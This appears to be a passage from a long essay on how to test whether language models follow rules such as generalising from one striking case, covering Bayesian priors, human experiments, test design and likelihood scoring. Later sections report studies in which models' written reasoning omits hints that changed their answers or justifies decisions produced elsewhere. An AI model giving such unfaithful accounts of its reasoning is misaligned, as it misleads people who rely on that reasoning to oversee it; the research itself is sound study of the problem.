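The rules about daxes and wudsy objects have no purpose beyond the experiment, but most everyday rules serve one. A household might ban shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes then breaks the text of the rule without defeating its purpose, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet follows the text but dirties the floor. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used stories like these to test whether language models consider both a rule's text and its purpose.

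Some of the stories came from an experiment that was already online, so models might have memorised people's answers. Nunes and colleagues wrote matching stories after the models' training data ended. In one old story, a blind man takes his guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. In the matching new story, a man with a disability takes in a service dog. The researchers asked 115 people and four language models whether the person in each story had broken the rule.

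The rule's text and purpose both affected the answers of the people and of every model, in the new stories as well as the old. People gave the text slightly less weight in the new stories, which the researchers hadn't intended, and all four models shifted in the same direction. In a later experiment, four newer models still responded to text and purpose when the researchers changed the instructions or reversed the answer scale. These results rule out the hypotheses that the models were repeating published answers to these stories or that they looked only at the wording of the rule.

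Nunes and colleagues also tested the effect of time pressure. People who must answer within four seconds rely more on a rule's purpose, while people who must wait 15 seconds rely more on its text. The models were told about these time limits but had to answer with a single number, so the instruction couldn't change how long they had before answering. A model that only imitated people should still have shown the human pattern. The instruction didn't change the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, and Gemini Pro and Claude 3 matched the human pattern only in part. Two of the four newer models shifted as people do, and the other two shifted differently. Imitation may therefore explain some of the models' answers, but it can't easily explain all of them.

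Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models have a general competence in applying rules, but their experiments don't exclude exemplar-based generalisation, because each new story closely resembles an old one. A system that treated the service dog as it had treated the guide dog would do very well without any general idea of what rules are for. A harder test would use unfamiliar rules with unusual purposes and include stories that look like a well-known case but require the opposite answer.

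The models' judgements can also depend on which other rules are in the prompt. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared how models judged the same case when given a rule alone and when given the full set of rules. Depending on the model, judgements changed significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, and nearly all the shifts were towards leniency. Some leniency may be reasonable, since one rule can limit another, but the shifts also affected rules meant to be strict, such as one about preventing imminent harm. A model that applies the shoe rule sensibly when it is the only rule might therefore apply it differently in a long list of house rules.

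## Hasty generalisation from one salient case, worked through

To find out whether a model follows the rule of generalising from one case, a tester has to state the rule precisely enough that some answers would break it. For the model that called the chess club eccentric, a reasonable candidate is:

- If one striking member of group G has feature F, conclude that members of G generally have F.

The tester has to decide what counts as "striking" before she sees any answers. Otherwise she could excuse every answer that broke the rule by saying the member wasn't striking enough. She might ask a panel of people to rate the descriptions in advance.

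"Generally" also needs a definition. *Generalization Bias in Science* (Peters, Krauss and Braganza, 2022) describes an experiment about imaginary animals called lorches. People tended to accept the sentence "Lorches have feature F" even when they knew that only a minority of lorches had it. But when they were first told that the sentence was true, they expected more than 90 per cent of lorches to have the feature. So if a model writes "the club's members are eccentric", the sentence could mean that a third of them are or that nearly all are. The tester can avoid this ambiguity by asking for a percentage and counting any answer above 50 as a generalisation.

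A model could also give answers that fit the rule for at least four other reasons:

- Uniformity: the model believes that members of G are much alike with respect to F, and reasons soundly from that belief.
- Copying: the model finds the known case that most resembles the question and repeats the answer that went with it.
- Hint: the model assumes that the user mentioned this member because he is typical.
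- Imitation: the model writes what people tend to write in reply to such questions.

A model could learn to write like people by picking up the rules they use, so the hypothesis that it imitates people overlaps with the hypothesis that it follows the rule. The two predict different behaviour only where people's writing departs from the rule.

### When one case is enough

John Stuart Mill asked in 1843 why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases a huge number of agreeing instances establish very little. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues answer in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (1983) that much depends on how much we expect members of the group to vary.

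A little probability theory makes this exact. Suppose a reasoner doesn't know what share of a group has some feature. She can spread her belief over all the possible shares from 0 to 1, and the Beta distributions are a convenient family of such spreads. Each has two settings, a and b, which work like counts of imaginary members she has already met with and without the feature. If she then meets n members at random and k of them have the feature, the probability that the next one has it is:

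(a + k) / (a + b + n)

With Beta(1,1), every share is equally likely at the start. One member with the feature raises the probability for the next from 1/2 to (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 1) = 2/3. Beta(0.1,0.1) puts most of the probability near 0 and 1, so it suits someone who expects nearly all members to have the feature or nearly none. One case then raises the probability for the next to 1.1 / 1.2, or about 0.92. Beta(10,10) suits someone who expects a fairly even mixture.

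| Starting belief | What she expects | Before any case | After 1 | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1,0.1) | nearly all or nearly none | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| Beta(1,1) | any share, equally | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Beta(10,10) | roughly half | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

All three reasoners correctly apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. One case changes the probabilities assigned by the reasoner who expects uniformity more than twenty cases change those assigned by the reasoner who expects a mixture.

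Striking features are usually rare, so a starting probability of one half is unrealistic for them. Suppose two reasoners both think there is a 1 per cent chance that a given chess player will turn up in armour. The first thinks players decide this individually, and starts with Beta(1,99). After she sees one armoured player, her probability that the next will wear armour is 2/101, or about 2 per cent. The second thinks whole clubs occasionally dress up for a match, and starts with Beta(0.001,0.099). The same observation raises her probability to 1.001/1.1, or about 91 per cent.

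The strength of the conclusion matters too. Someone who starts with a Beta(1,1) prior and meets one eccentric member should give a probability of 0.75 to the claim that more than half of the members are eccentric, but only 0.19 to the claim that more than nine-tenths are.

These figures assume that the reasoner met the member by chance. In a club of 30 where every number of eccentrics from 0 to 30 is equally likely, if a user picks a member at random and he turns out to be eccentric, the probability that another member is eccentric rises to 2/3, as before. But if the user searches the club for an eccentric and finds one, she learns only that the number isn't zero. The other 29 members may include any number of eccentrics from 0 to 29, all equally likely, so the probability that any one of them is eccentric is still 1/2. *Training Sensitivity to Biased Samples in Inductive Reasoning* (Goswami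 and Hayes, 2023) states the general principle that Bayesian reasoners should generalise less from members chosen for having the feature than from members chosen for belonging to the group. People usually hear about a striking member because he is striking, which is a good reason to distrust the candidate rule even when nothing else is known about the group.

### What people do with one case

People's answers in Nisbett and colleagues' island study look a lot like the table. The 46 students, most of whom had never taken a statistics course, read about one, three or twenty examples of each imaginary kind. The most useful questions were about an obese, brown-skinned man from a tribe called the Barratos. From this one man, students most often estimated that 100 per cent of the tribe's men had brown skin, but their estimates for obesity depended on sample size. Since both questions were about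 one member of the same tribe, the candidate rule can't explain the difference. If anything, obesity was the more striking feature, yet students generalised from it less.

In the reasons they gave, 31 of the 46 students said that the tribe would be uniform in skin colour, while 31 said that it would vary in obesity. The five students who expected uniformity in weight estimated on average that 79 per cent of the men were obese, compared with 53 per cent among those who expected variation. But five students is a small group, and people may think of reasons after they have answered. The evidence that beliefs about uniformity affect generalisation would be stronger if changing those beliefs changed how far people generalised.

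George Quattrone and Edward Jones came close to this in 1980. They showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of one student making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and asked what 100 students in the same position had chosen. Viewers generalised more when they thought the student came from the other university, whose students they knew less well and could more easily imagine as all alike. Nisbett and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 students at Michigan. Some first listed the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in the video, a task meant to remind them how much its students had in common. These viewers generalised more from the single choice than the others did.

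Still, people don't always treat small samples as a sound reasoner would. In another of Nisbett and colleagues' experiments, students advised a boy called David on which of two colleges to attend. His friends had studied at both and preferred one, but he had spent a day at each and preferred the other. Of these students, 74 per cent recommended the college David had liked. When other students read that he had chosen what to see by dropping a pencil on a list, only 56 per cent recommended that college, although choosing at random made his visits better evidence. Students who compared the two versions directly usually recognised this. The pencil probably reminded readers of chance, so they trusted the visits less.

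A person's own opinion is also a sample of one. People tend to overestimate how many others share their answers to questions about personality, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that some of this is reasonable. Someone who starts with a Beta(1,1) prior and counts her own answer as the first case should expect two-thirds of other people to agree with her. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, found that people kept overusing their own answers even after learning about the bias and seeing how others had answered. They discuss the hypothesis that the habit "merely mimics" sound reasoning. If that is right, people conform to Bayes' rule in some of these judgements without following it.

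The best-known evidence for something like the candidate rule comes from a 1980 study in which Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave people a story about a woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a control group neither. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook summary, describes the story as being about a person who abuses the welfare system. The story made readers' attitudes to welfare less positive whether they believed she was typical or atypical.

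The experimenters had told the second group that the case was unrepresentative, so neither uniformity nor a hint easily explains that group's response. But the response was an attitude to welfare, and readers could have lowered their opinion of welfare without concluding anything about recipients in general. Even an unusual case of abuse shows that the system *can* be abused, which is some reason to think less of it. To test the candidate rule, the experimenters would have needed to ask readers what share of recipients behave as the woman did.

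People also make exceptions that the candidate rule doesn't allow. Peters and colleagues argue that people generalise by default, but point out that someone with a stereotype of a group seldom gives it up after meeting members who contradict it. If people were simply following the rule, they would generalise from a striking counterexample as readily as from any other striking member.

### Designing the test

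A test of the candidate rule on a language model could vary four things: how many members the question describes (one, three or twenty), whether the feature tends to be uniform within such groups, whether the description is vivid or plain, and whether the user calls the members typical, atypical or neither. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 versions of each question. The tester should write the questions about many invented groups, so that the answers can't be in the model's training data.

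| Hypothesis | Effect of describing more members | Effect of a more uniform feature | Effect of a plainer description | Effect of calling the member atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate rule | little, because one is enough | none | less generalising | none |
| Uniformity | more generalising if the feature varies | much more generalising | none | little or no generalising |
| Copying | none, unless a different known case becomes the closest | none, unless the known cases differ in this respect | may change which known case is closest | none, unless known cases included such remarks |
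| Hint | somewhat more generalising | little | less generalising if vividness made the member seem important | little or no generalising |
| Imitation | as in the island study | as in the island study | less, if people write more freely about vivid cases | little, if readers of the welfare story are a guide |

The most useful questions describe one vivid member of a varied group and add that he is atypical. A user might say that one member of a sailing club keeps a crocodile and is nothing like the others, then ask what percentage of the members keep dangerous animals. A model that follows the rule should still give a figure above 50%, while one that relies on uniformity or on a hint should give a low figure.

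The tester can say that a computer picked the member at random, to check whether the model generalises because it believes the group is uniform or because it takes the user's choice of member as a hint. A model that relies on hints should then generalise less, because nothing suggests that the user chose him for a reason. A model that reasons soundly from its beliefs about the group should generalise at least as much, because a random pick is better evidence. The candidate rule applies in the same way to both kinds of pick.

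A test for copying needs questions that closely resemble familiar ones whose usual answer is the opposite of the one the rule gives. Many texts warn against judging a nationality by one of its members. Asked about an invented country after a description of one striking visitor from it, a model that copies should therefore refuse to generalise, while a model that follows the rule should generalise.

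Imitation is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from the rule, because it is consistent with any pattern found in people's writing. The tester could ask for the same estimate as part of a gossip column and as part of an insurer's report. People presumably write more carefully for insurers, so imitation predicts that the figure will change, while the candidate rule doesn't. But if the figure did change, the tester couldn't yet conclude that the model has no rule. The model might follow the candidate rule in casual writing and a stricter one in reports, and she would have to test that narrower claim on new questions.

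### Scoring the answers

Suppose the tester asks 20 questions on which the candidate rule predicts that the model will generalise, and the model does so in 18. She allows a model that follows the rule to slip 10 per cent of the time. As a rival, she takes the hypothesis that each answer is equally likely to go either way. The probability of this particular series of answers is:

- if the model follows the rule: 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0015
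- if each answer has probability one half: 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1,570. If the tester initially thought the rule 100 times less probable than the rival, she should now think it nearly 16 times more probable.

The strength of this evidence depends on the rival, and few serious rivals predict answers no better than a coin does. If she compares the rule with a version of imitation on which the model generalises 80 per cent of the time, the ratio is (0.9/0.8)¹⁸ × (0.1/0.2)², which is only about 2. Even if the model really generalised 90 per cent of the time, she would need about 80 questions to expect odds of 20 to 1. The same answers give a ratio of 9¹⁶, or nearly two million billion, against a version of uniformity that predicts the opposite answer every time, with the same 10 per cent of slips.

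The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. If all 20 questions are rewordings of the one about the sailing club, a single quirk could produce all 20 answers. In the worst case they would count as one answer, with a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

Repeating the questions helps show whether the two wrong answers were slips. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, asked language models to work out rules from examples, some of which were wrong. In some tests, adding wrong examples left a model's accuracy unchanged even though 30 per cent of the problems switched between solved and failed. The tester should therefore compare answers question by question. If the model slips at random 10 per cent of the time, its answers in two rounds should agree on about 82 per cent of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If it gets the same two questions wrong every time, the rule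 probably has exceptions she hasn't listed.

None of this can determine what form the rule takes inside the model. Compare a model that consults a written version of the candidate rule with one that has only tacit knowledge of it. If both give the predicted answer 90 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is:

(0.9/0.9)¹⁸ × (0.1/0.1)² = 1

As with He and colleagues' two matched networks, asking more questions wouldn't help. The ratio is also 1 between Single, the imaginary model with one mechanism for these answers, and Patchwork, which has thousands.

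A pair of systems in Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, comes close to this. The paper uses the number game, in which a hidden program produces numbers from 1 to 100 and players judge which other numbers it would produce. A standard Bayesian model of the game contains an explicit list of 5,084 hypotheses, such as "multiples of 10" and "numbers from 50 to 60", and calculates the probability of each. Lake and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 artificial rounds generated from this model. They didn't give the network this list, and it doesn't go through hypotheses one by one when it answers. On 5,100 new judgements, its probabilities correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.997.

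Even a difference this small can add up over a long record. When Lake and colleagues used both systems to predict people's answers, the Bayesian model's log-likelihood was about 103 higher, an enormous advantage in odds. But this advantage came from imperfect copying, and an exact copy would have predicted people's answers equally well.

### Overgeneralised summaries

Language models do overgeneralise in one ordinary task, summarising research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

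- dropping the quantity, as when "75% of the patients improved" becomes "patients improve"
- changing the past tense to the present, so that a result about one sample seems to hold in general
- turning a finding into a recommendation

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion of one of these kinds. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts, and 80 did when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. The excess over the originals ranged from 26 to 73 per cent for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, but was never more than 20 per cent for the Claude models. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full articles with experts' summaries of the same articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries.

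This is good evidence of an effect that the candidate rule might produce, but it doesn't support the rule in particular. The models were summarising whole studies, often of many patients, rather than reasoning from one striking member of a group. Summaries also have to be short, and numbers and qualifications are easy to cut. Imitation is another plausible explanation, since people make similar changes. In an experiment that Peters and colleagues describe, people tried to memorise statements about many members of an imaginary species, and misremembered 63.5 per cent of them as statements about the species as a whole.

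One result fits poorly with a firm rule of any kind. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, when a model always picks its most probable next word, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7. If the models were applying a rule and making occasional errors, we would expect their most probable wording to show the rule most clearly.

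Researchers could test the candidate rule more directly by asking the model to summarise reports about a single patient. They could allow each summary as many words as the original report, and compare a vivid case with a dull one. If only the vivid case led to claims about patients in general, shortening would no longer explain the result.

### Other biases in CogBias

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for several biases that psychologists have studied in people. The models answered each question with and without a possible trigger for the bias. For example, a model might have to say whether a disease affects more or less than 80 per cent of people before estimating the true figure. On questions about judgement, these triggers moved the models' answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on average on a 100-point scale.

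None of this tests the candidate rule directly. The judgement questions concern neglected background rates, irrelevant starting figures, money already spent and a preference for leaving things as they are. Another set checks whether models apply a stereotype of a group to an individual, which is the reverse of generalising from an individual to the group. A third set concerns how the form of information affects a choice. Huang and colleagues wrote prompts for it about vivid events being easier to recall, but the questions measured whether a model's choice changed with the order of the options.

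Huang and colleagues also gave the two open models pairs of prompts, one encouraging reliance on a heuristic and the other discouraging it. A simple classifier identified which prompt a model had received from the model's internal activity, with an average accuracy of 97.8 per cent. But both prompts described the heuristic in words, so the classifier may have detected the advice rather than the bias. The researchers then altered the activity in the direction they had found by comparing it under the two prompts, which reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent. This is better evidence that the internal state matters, though for Qwen the change aimed at judgement biases also lowered scores on some general tests by up to 19 points. The same method could be useful for the candidate rule if researchers first found questions on which a model reliably follows it.

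### One example in the number game

The number game is closer to the candidate rule, because it tests how far a system goes beyond a single example. People go quite far in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), where those who know only that 16 belongs to a hidden concept give 64 about a 50 per cent chance of belonging too. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compares people's answers in the game with those of OpenAI's o1-mini. After one number, such as 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of 5, while o1-mini rarely accepted anything but 15. With more examples o1-mini found the mathematical pattern, and after four its answers were about as close as people's to those of the standard Bayesian model.

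Bazigaran and Sohn suggest that o1-mini chooses the concept that makes the examples most probable, regardless of how plausible the concept was beforehand. If a program picks at random from the multiples of 5 up to 100, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing 15. If it can produce only 15, the chance is 1, so this method selects "only 15". After 15 and 70, "only 15" is impossible. The multiples of 5 then give the examples a probability of 1/20², or 1 in 400, while the range from 15 to 70 contains 56 numbers and gives 1/56², or 1 in 3,136, so the method selects the multiples of 5.

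This explanation fitted o1-mini best among those that Bazigaran and Sohn tried, but not very well. It scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 means the greatest possible difference. The comparison with people also has a weakness, because the figures for people average yes/no answers from at least nine individuals, whereas those for o1-mini average ten runs of the same model. If o1-mini gave 20 a 40 per cent chance of belonging and always answered "no" to anything below 50 per cent, it would appear not to generalise at all. People who were equally unsure could draw the line at different points, and their average would then show some generalisation.

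The wording of the question also matters. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested whether five models prefer narrow concepts as examples accumulate. Suppose a program has produced 2, 16 and 4. Up to 100, there are 7 powers of 2 and 50 even numbers, so the three examples are (50/7)³, or about 364, times more probable under "powers of 2" than under "even numbers", compared with about 7 times for the 2 alone. People are sensitive to this difference, but the models showed little sign of it when simply asked which numbers belonged. When the prompt listed each number's properties, GPT-4o's preferences came very close to people's. So at least some of these failures came from not considering the right concepts, rather than from an inability to weigh them.

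A player of the number game has to work out what the group is, whereas the candidate rule applies to a known group, and a number like 15 isn't especially striking. But the results count against a broader rule of generalising from one case on any subject. GPT-4o, which appears in both kinds of study, greatly broadened the conclusions of medical research, yet Bazigaran and Sohn found that it generalised even less well than o1-mini in the number game. A single tendency to leap from little evidence to a general conclusion would have shown up in both tasks.

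The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all of these and may behave differently. Even for the older models, the studies show at most the kind of effect the candidate rule would produce. None of the studies described one striking member of a varied group to a model, called him atypical, and then asked how common a feature is in the group. The rule differs most clearly from uniformity and from a hint in that case.

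## Rules stated in prompts, written reasoning and self-reports

The test questions about sailing clubs and invented countries never mention the candidate rule, so the tester has to infer it from the answers. Because language models read and write sentences, she can also put the rule in the prompt, look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or ask the model afterwards how it reached its conclusion. A sentence can state the rule even if nothing in the weights does, but it counts as an explicit representation only if the model uses it when it answers.

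### Rules in the prompt

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Instruction Following*, tested whether language models apply rules of inference that a prompt supplies. A rule such as "if person A likes person B, then person B likes person A" contains variables, so the model has to work out whether the rule applies and who A and B are. An ordinary instruction, such as "do not repeat the secret key", specifies exactly what to do.

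The researchers gave seven models questions with no rule, with only the relevant rule, or with the relevant rule and either two or thirty irrelevant ones. The relevant rule usually improved the answers, especially for family stories and legal cases that took several steps, but adding irrelevant rules usually reduced the benefit. Better answers are weak evidence that a model applied the rule, because the rule may only have cued information the model had already learned. For example, a model given the rule "a mother's brother is an uncle" could answer "uncle" using what it learned about families in training.

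To separate rule-following from reliance on prior knowledge, Sun and colleagues replaced the conclusion of each rule with a random wrong one and counted the answer that followed from the altered rule as correct. For example, an altered rule might make a mother's brother a grandson. A model that follows the rule should answer "grandson", while one that relies on prior knowledge should answer "uncle". The table shows scores with a single rule in the prompt, first for true rules and then for altered ones.

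| Model | Family stories | Sorting toxic text | Everyday inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.5% / 98.5% | 99.7% / 100.0% | 97.1% / 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.7% / 78.7% | 100.0% / 12.9% | 98.6% / 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% / 37.5% | 99.7% / 8.2% | 88.7% / 86.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.4% / 26.2% | 90.9% / 62.1% | 97.2% / 33.6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on altered rules are good evidence that the words in the prompt determined its answers, since it would have been unlikely to give those wrong answers otherwise. GPT-4o, a stronger model, almost never followed the altered rules for sorting toxic text. Yet it was able to follow them, because it did so 68.4 per cent of the time when the prompt also contained two irrelevant rules. It may have treated a single false rule as a mistake in the prompt.

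A low score on altered rules can reflect a preference for the truth, so the prompt should make clear that the tester wants the rule applied anyway. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reports that models reasoned more accurately from false premises when the prompt first had them acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual.

A model could also score highly with one rule in the prompt by copying the rule's conclusion without checking its condition. When the prompt contained three rules, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on altered family rules fell from 98.5 to 43.9 per cent. Copying one of three different conclusions at random would give a score of about 33 per cent. The model's score on true rules also fell, to 63.8 per cent, so it had trouble choosing the right rule even when the rule agreed with common knowledge.

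Sun and colleagues also had models name a rule before applying it. The models tended to choose the wrong rule when the conditions were long chains of relatives. When the conditions were simple but the conclusions were odd, they tended to choose the right rule but then fail to draw its conclusion.

These models are old, but the same design would work for the candidate rule. The tester could add a reversed version to some prompts, telling the model to conclude that members of a group generally lack a feature if one striking member has it. She would mix this rule with others and state that the questions concern an invented world. If the model then answered that few members of the sailing club keep dangerous animals, and gave its usual answers wherever the reversed rule didn't apply, that would be strong evidence that the written rule guided it. This result wouldn't show which rule, if any, the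 model follows when the prompt doesn't contain one.

### Changing the written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Suppose one writes "one member is a good guide to the rest" and then calls the chess club eccentric. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that such text is just more output, so we can't assume it shows how the model got its answer. But the text is also input, because the model reads what it has already written as it produces each new word. The sentence could therefore guide the answer just as a rule in the prompt could.

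*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a question to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. If the answer depends on the reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the answer. If the model bypasses the reasoning, that reasoning may still be sensible and agree with the answer without contributing to it.

Deleting the sentence that states the rule can leave a model's answer unchanged even when the answer depends on the rule. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still recover the right answer from the other steps when a single important step was removed or replaced with filler. If the model has already written "so the others are probably eccentric too", deleting the rule may make no difference. The tester should also remove everything after the rule and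 let the model continue from there. She could then replace the rule with its opposite, "one member is a poor guide to the rest", and compare the answers.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a model's reasoning mattered without rewriting any. They cut off the reasoning at each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that its error might lie in the coordinates of point A. After that sentence, 47 of the 50 continuations reached the original answer, up from 26 before it. An earlier sentence about a possible error in the problem setup sounded much the same but had no effect. Language models did poorly at identifying the important steps from the text alone.

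This measure can also miss an answer's dependence on a written step. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that would evaluate a logical expression correctly from any starting point. A step that works out part of the expression then scores zero, although writing something different there might have led the model to a wrong answer. Similarly, if a model always writes that one member is a good guide and always calls the club eccentric, the sentence about the member can't raise the probability of the answer, because the answer was already certain. Replacing that sentence with its opposite could still change the answer.

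Du and colleagues also found that a small model was likely to succeed from the first step in 61 per cent of responses with its "thinking" mode on, compared with 24 per cent with it off. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it started writing. That doesn't follow, because every continuation from the first step included fresh reasoning, and the model may have solved the problems then.

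Researchers can test whether a model already has its answer by interrupting its reasoning and making it answer at once. Boppana, Ma and colleagues did this with two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, in *Reasoning Theater* (2026). On questions that mostly require recall, the forced answers usually matched the final ones from early on, long before anyone could have told the answer from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the forced answers started close to chance and improved at closer to the rate at which the text revealed the answer. So the written steps seem to contribute more when the problem is hard. Deciding what to say about a chess club takes little calculation, so the model probably doesn't need its written reasoning there.

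Written reasoning may justify a decision that the reasoning did not produce. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to change whether they decided to use a software tool. This reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the models' written reasoning often justified the new decision. The researchers could also often predict the original decision from activity recorded before the reasoning began.

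*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that a test on a smaller model didn't reproduce the early signals Boppana and colleagues had found. Just before the model mentioned an option it would later reject, its activity indicated that option 79 per cent of the time and its final answer only 30 per cent of the time. A signal that looks like a decision may only indicate the next option the model will discuss.

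### Influences that the reasoning omits

Researchers can also check whether a model mentions something they know affected its answer. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours B, and look at the cases in which the model switches to B. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young tested 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

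These figures depend partly on how the responses are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The figures also depend on which text is searched. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer would miss most of them.

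A model can mention a hint in its reasoning without writing that it will act on the hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only reasoning that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. They planted signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked about matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material like emails than when a summary stated it. They also recorded it less often when the same text came from a software tool instead of the user's message. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tool text and user messages in seven models and widened it in four.

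Even reasoning that mentions the hint may have no effect on the answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 anecdotes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 per cent of its responses contained at least one reasoning step that clearly changed the probability of its answer, compared with only 15 per cent with a hint, because the hint had usually determined the answer before the reasoning started.

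A model might write sensible remarks about sample size and still estimate that 80 per cent of the sailing club keeps dangerous animals, because the crocodile was described so vividly. Vividness may have affected the estimate even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it, so the tester has to change the description and see whether the estimate changes.

### Explanations after the fact

People also misidentify the causes of their choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling more than we can know* (1977) that people often explain their actions by thinking of a plausible cause rather than observing the real one. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that the position had affected them.

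Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in one of the company's Claude models. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1.

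Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding. The model's explanation describes a correct method for getting 95, so the model conforms to the rule it describes. It can also state the rule, as Quine demanded, but the rule apparently didn't produce the answer. Anthropic's researchers say their tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, so the evidence that the two paths exist is stronger than the evidence that nothing resembling carrying happens anywhere in the network.

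### Reports of learned tendencies

Other experiments in 2025 found that models could describe themselves correctly. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices, without any text that called the choices risky or described the model. When asked how it would describe its approach to choosing between two lotteries, a trained model answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

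In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked for more precise reports. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 imaginary characters. One of them, Macbeth, chose between flats that differed in five features, including floor area and ceiling height. A random number from −100 to 100 set how much he valued each feature. The training examples contained his choices but not these numbers, and the models could not use common sense to guess his preferences, because he was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them.

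The researchers used new choices by the trained models to estimate how strongly each feature influenced those choices, then asked the models to report this. The reports correlated with the estimates at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Before training, the same models' reports correlated at 0.10 and −0.01. Having the models practise reporting the numbers for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite a study of people in which the correlation was about 0.80.

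These reports accurately describe the models' choices, but not necessarily how the models made them. The researchers calculated the estimates by fitting a weighted sum to the choices, and a model could make choices that fit such a sum without calculating one. Plunkett and colleagues also allow that the training may have disposed the models to give accurate reports without examining their own processes.

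Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense requires more than an accurate report. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and the model must also have representations about those states. They consider Plunkett and colleagues' controls strong, but note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge. A report can still be useful evidence without being introspection in this sense, just as a smoke alarm's noise is good evidence of smoke even though the alarm has no representation of its own sensor.

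A model could plausibly give such reports without introspection. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites research in which training on a narrow task acted like adding one constant push to a model's internal activity. The same push could make the model choose the risky lottery and call itself risk-seeking. Its report would then be right because it shared a cause with the behaviour. But the research also found that this self-awareness deteriorates when a behaviour appears only after a particular trigger. This is a reason to doubt reports about the candidate rule, which applies only when a question describes a single striking member.

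Other work from 2026 found mixed results:

- In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the feature that models named as decisive only partly matched the one that best explained their choices. The two differed in 42 per cent of the closest quarter of decisions, where several features mattered almost equally, but some mismatches remained where one feature clearly dominated.
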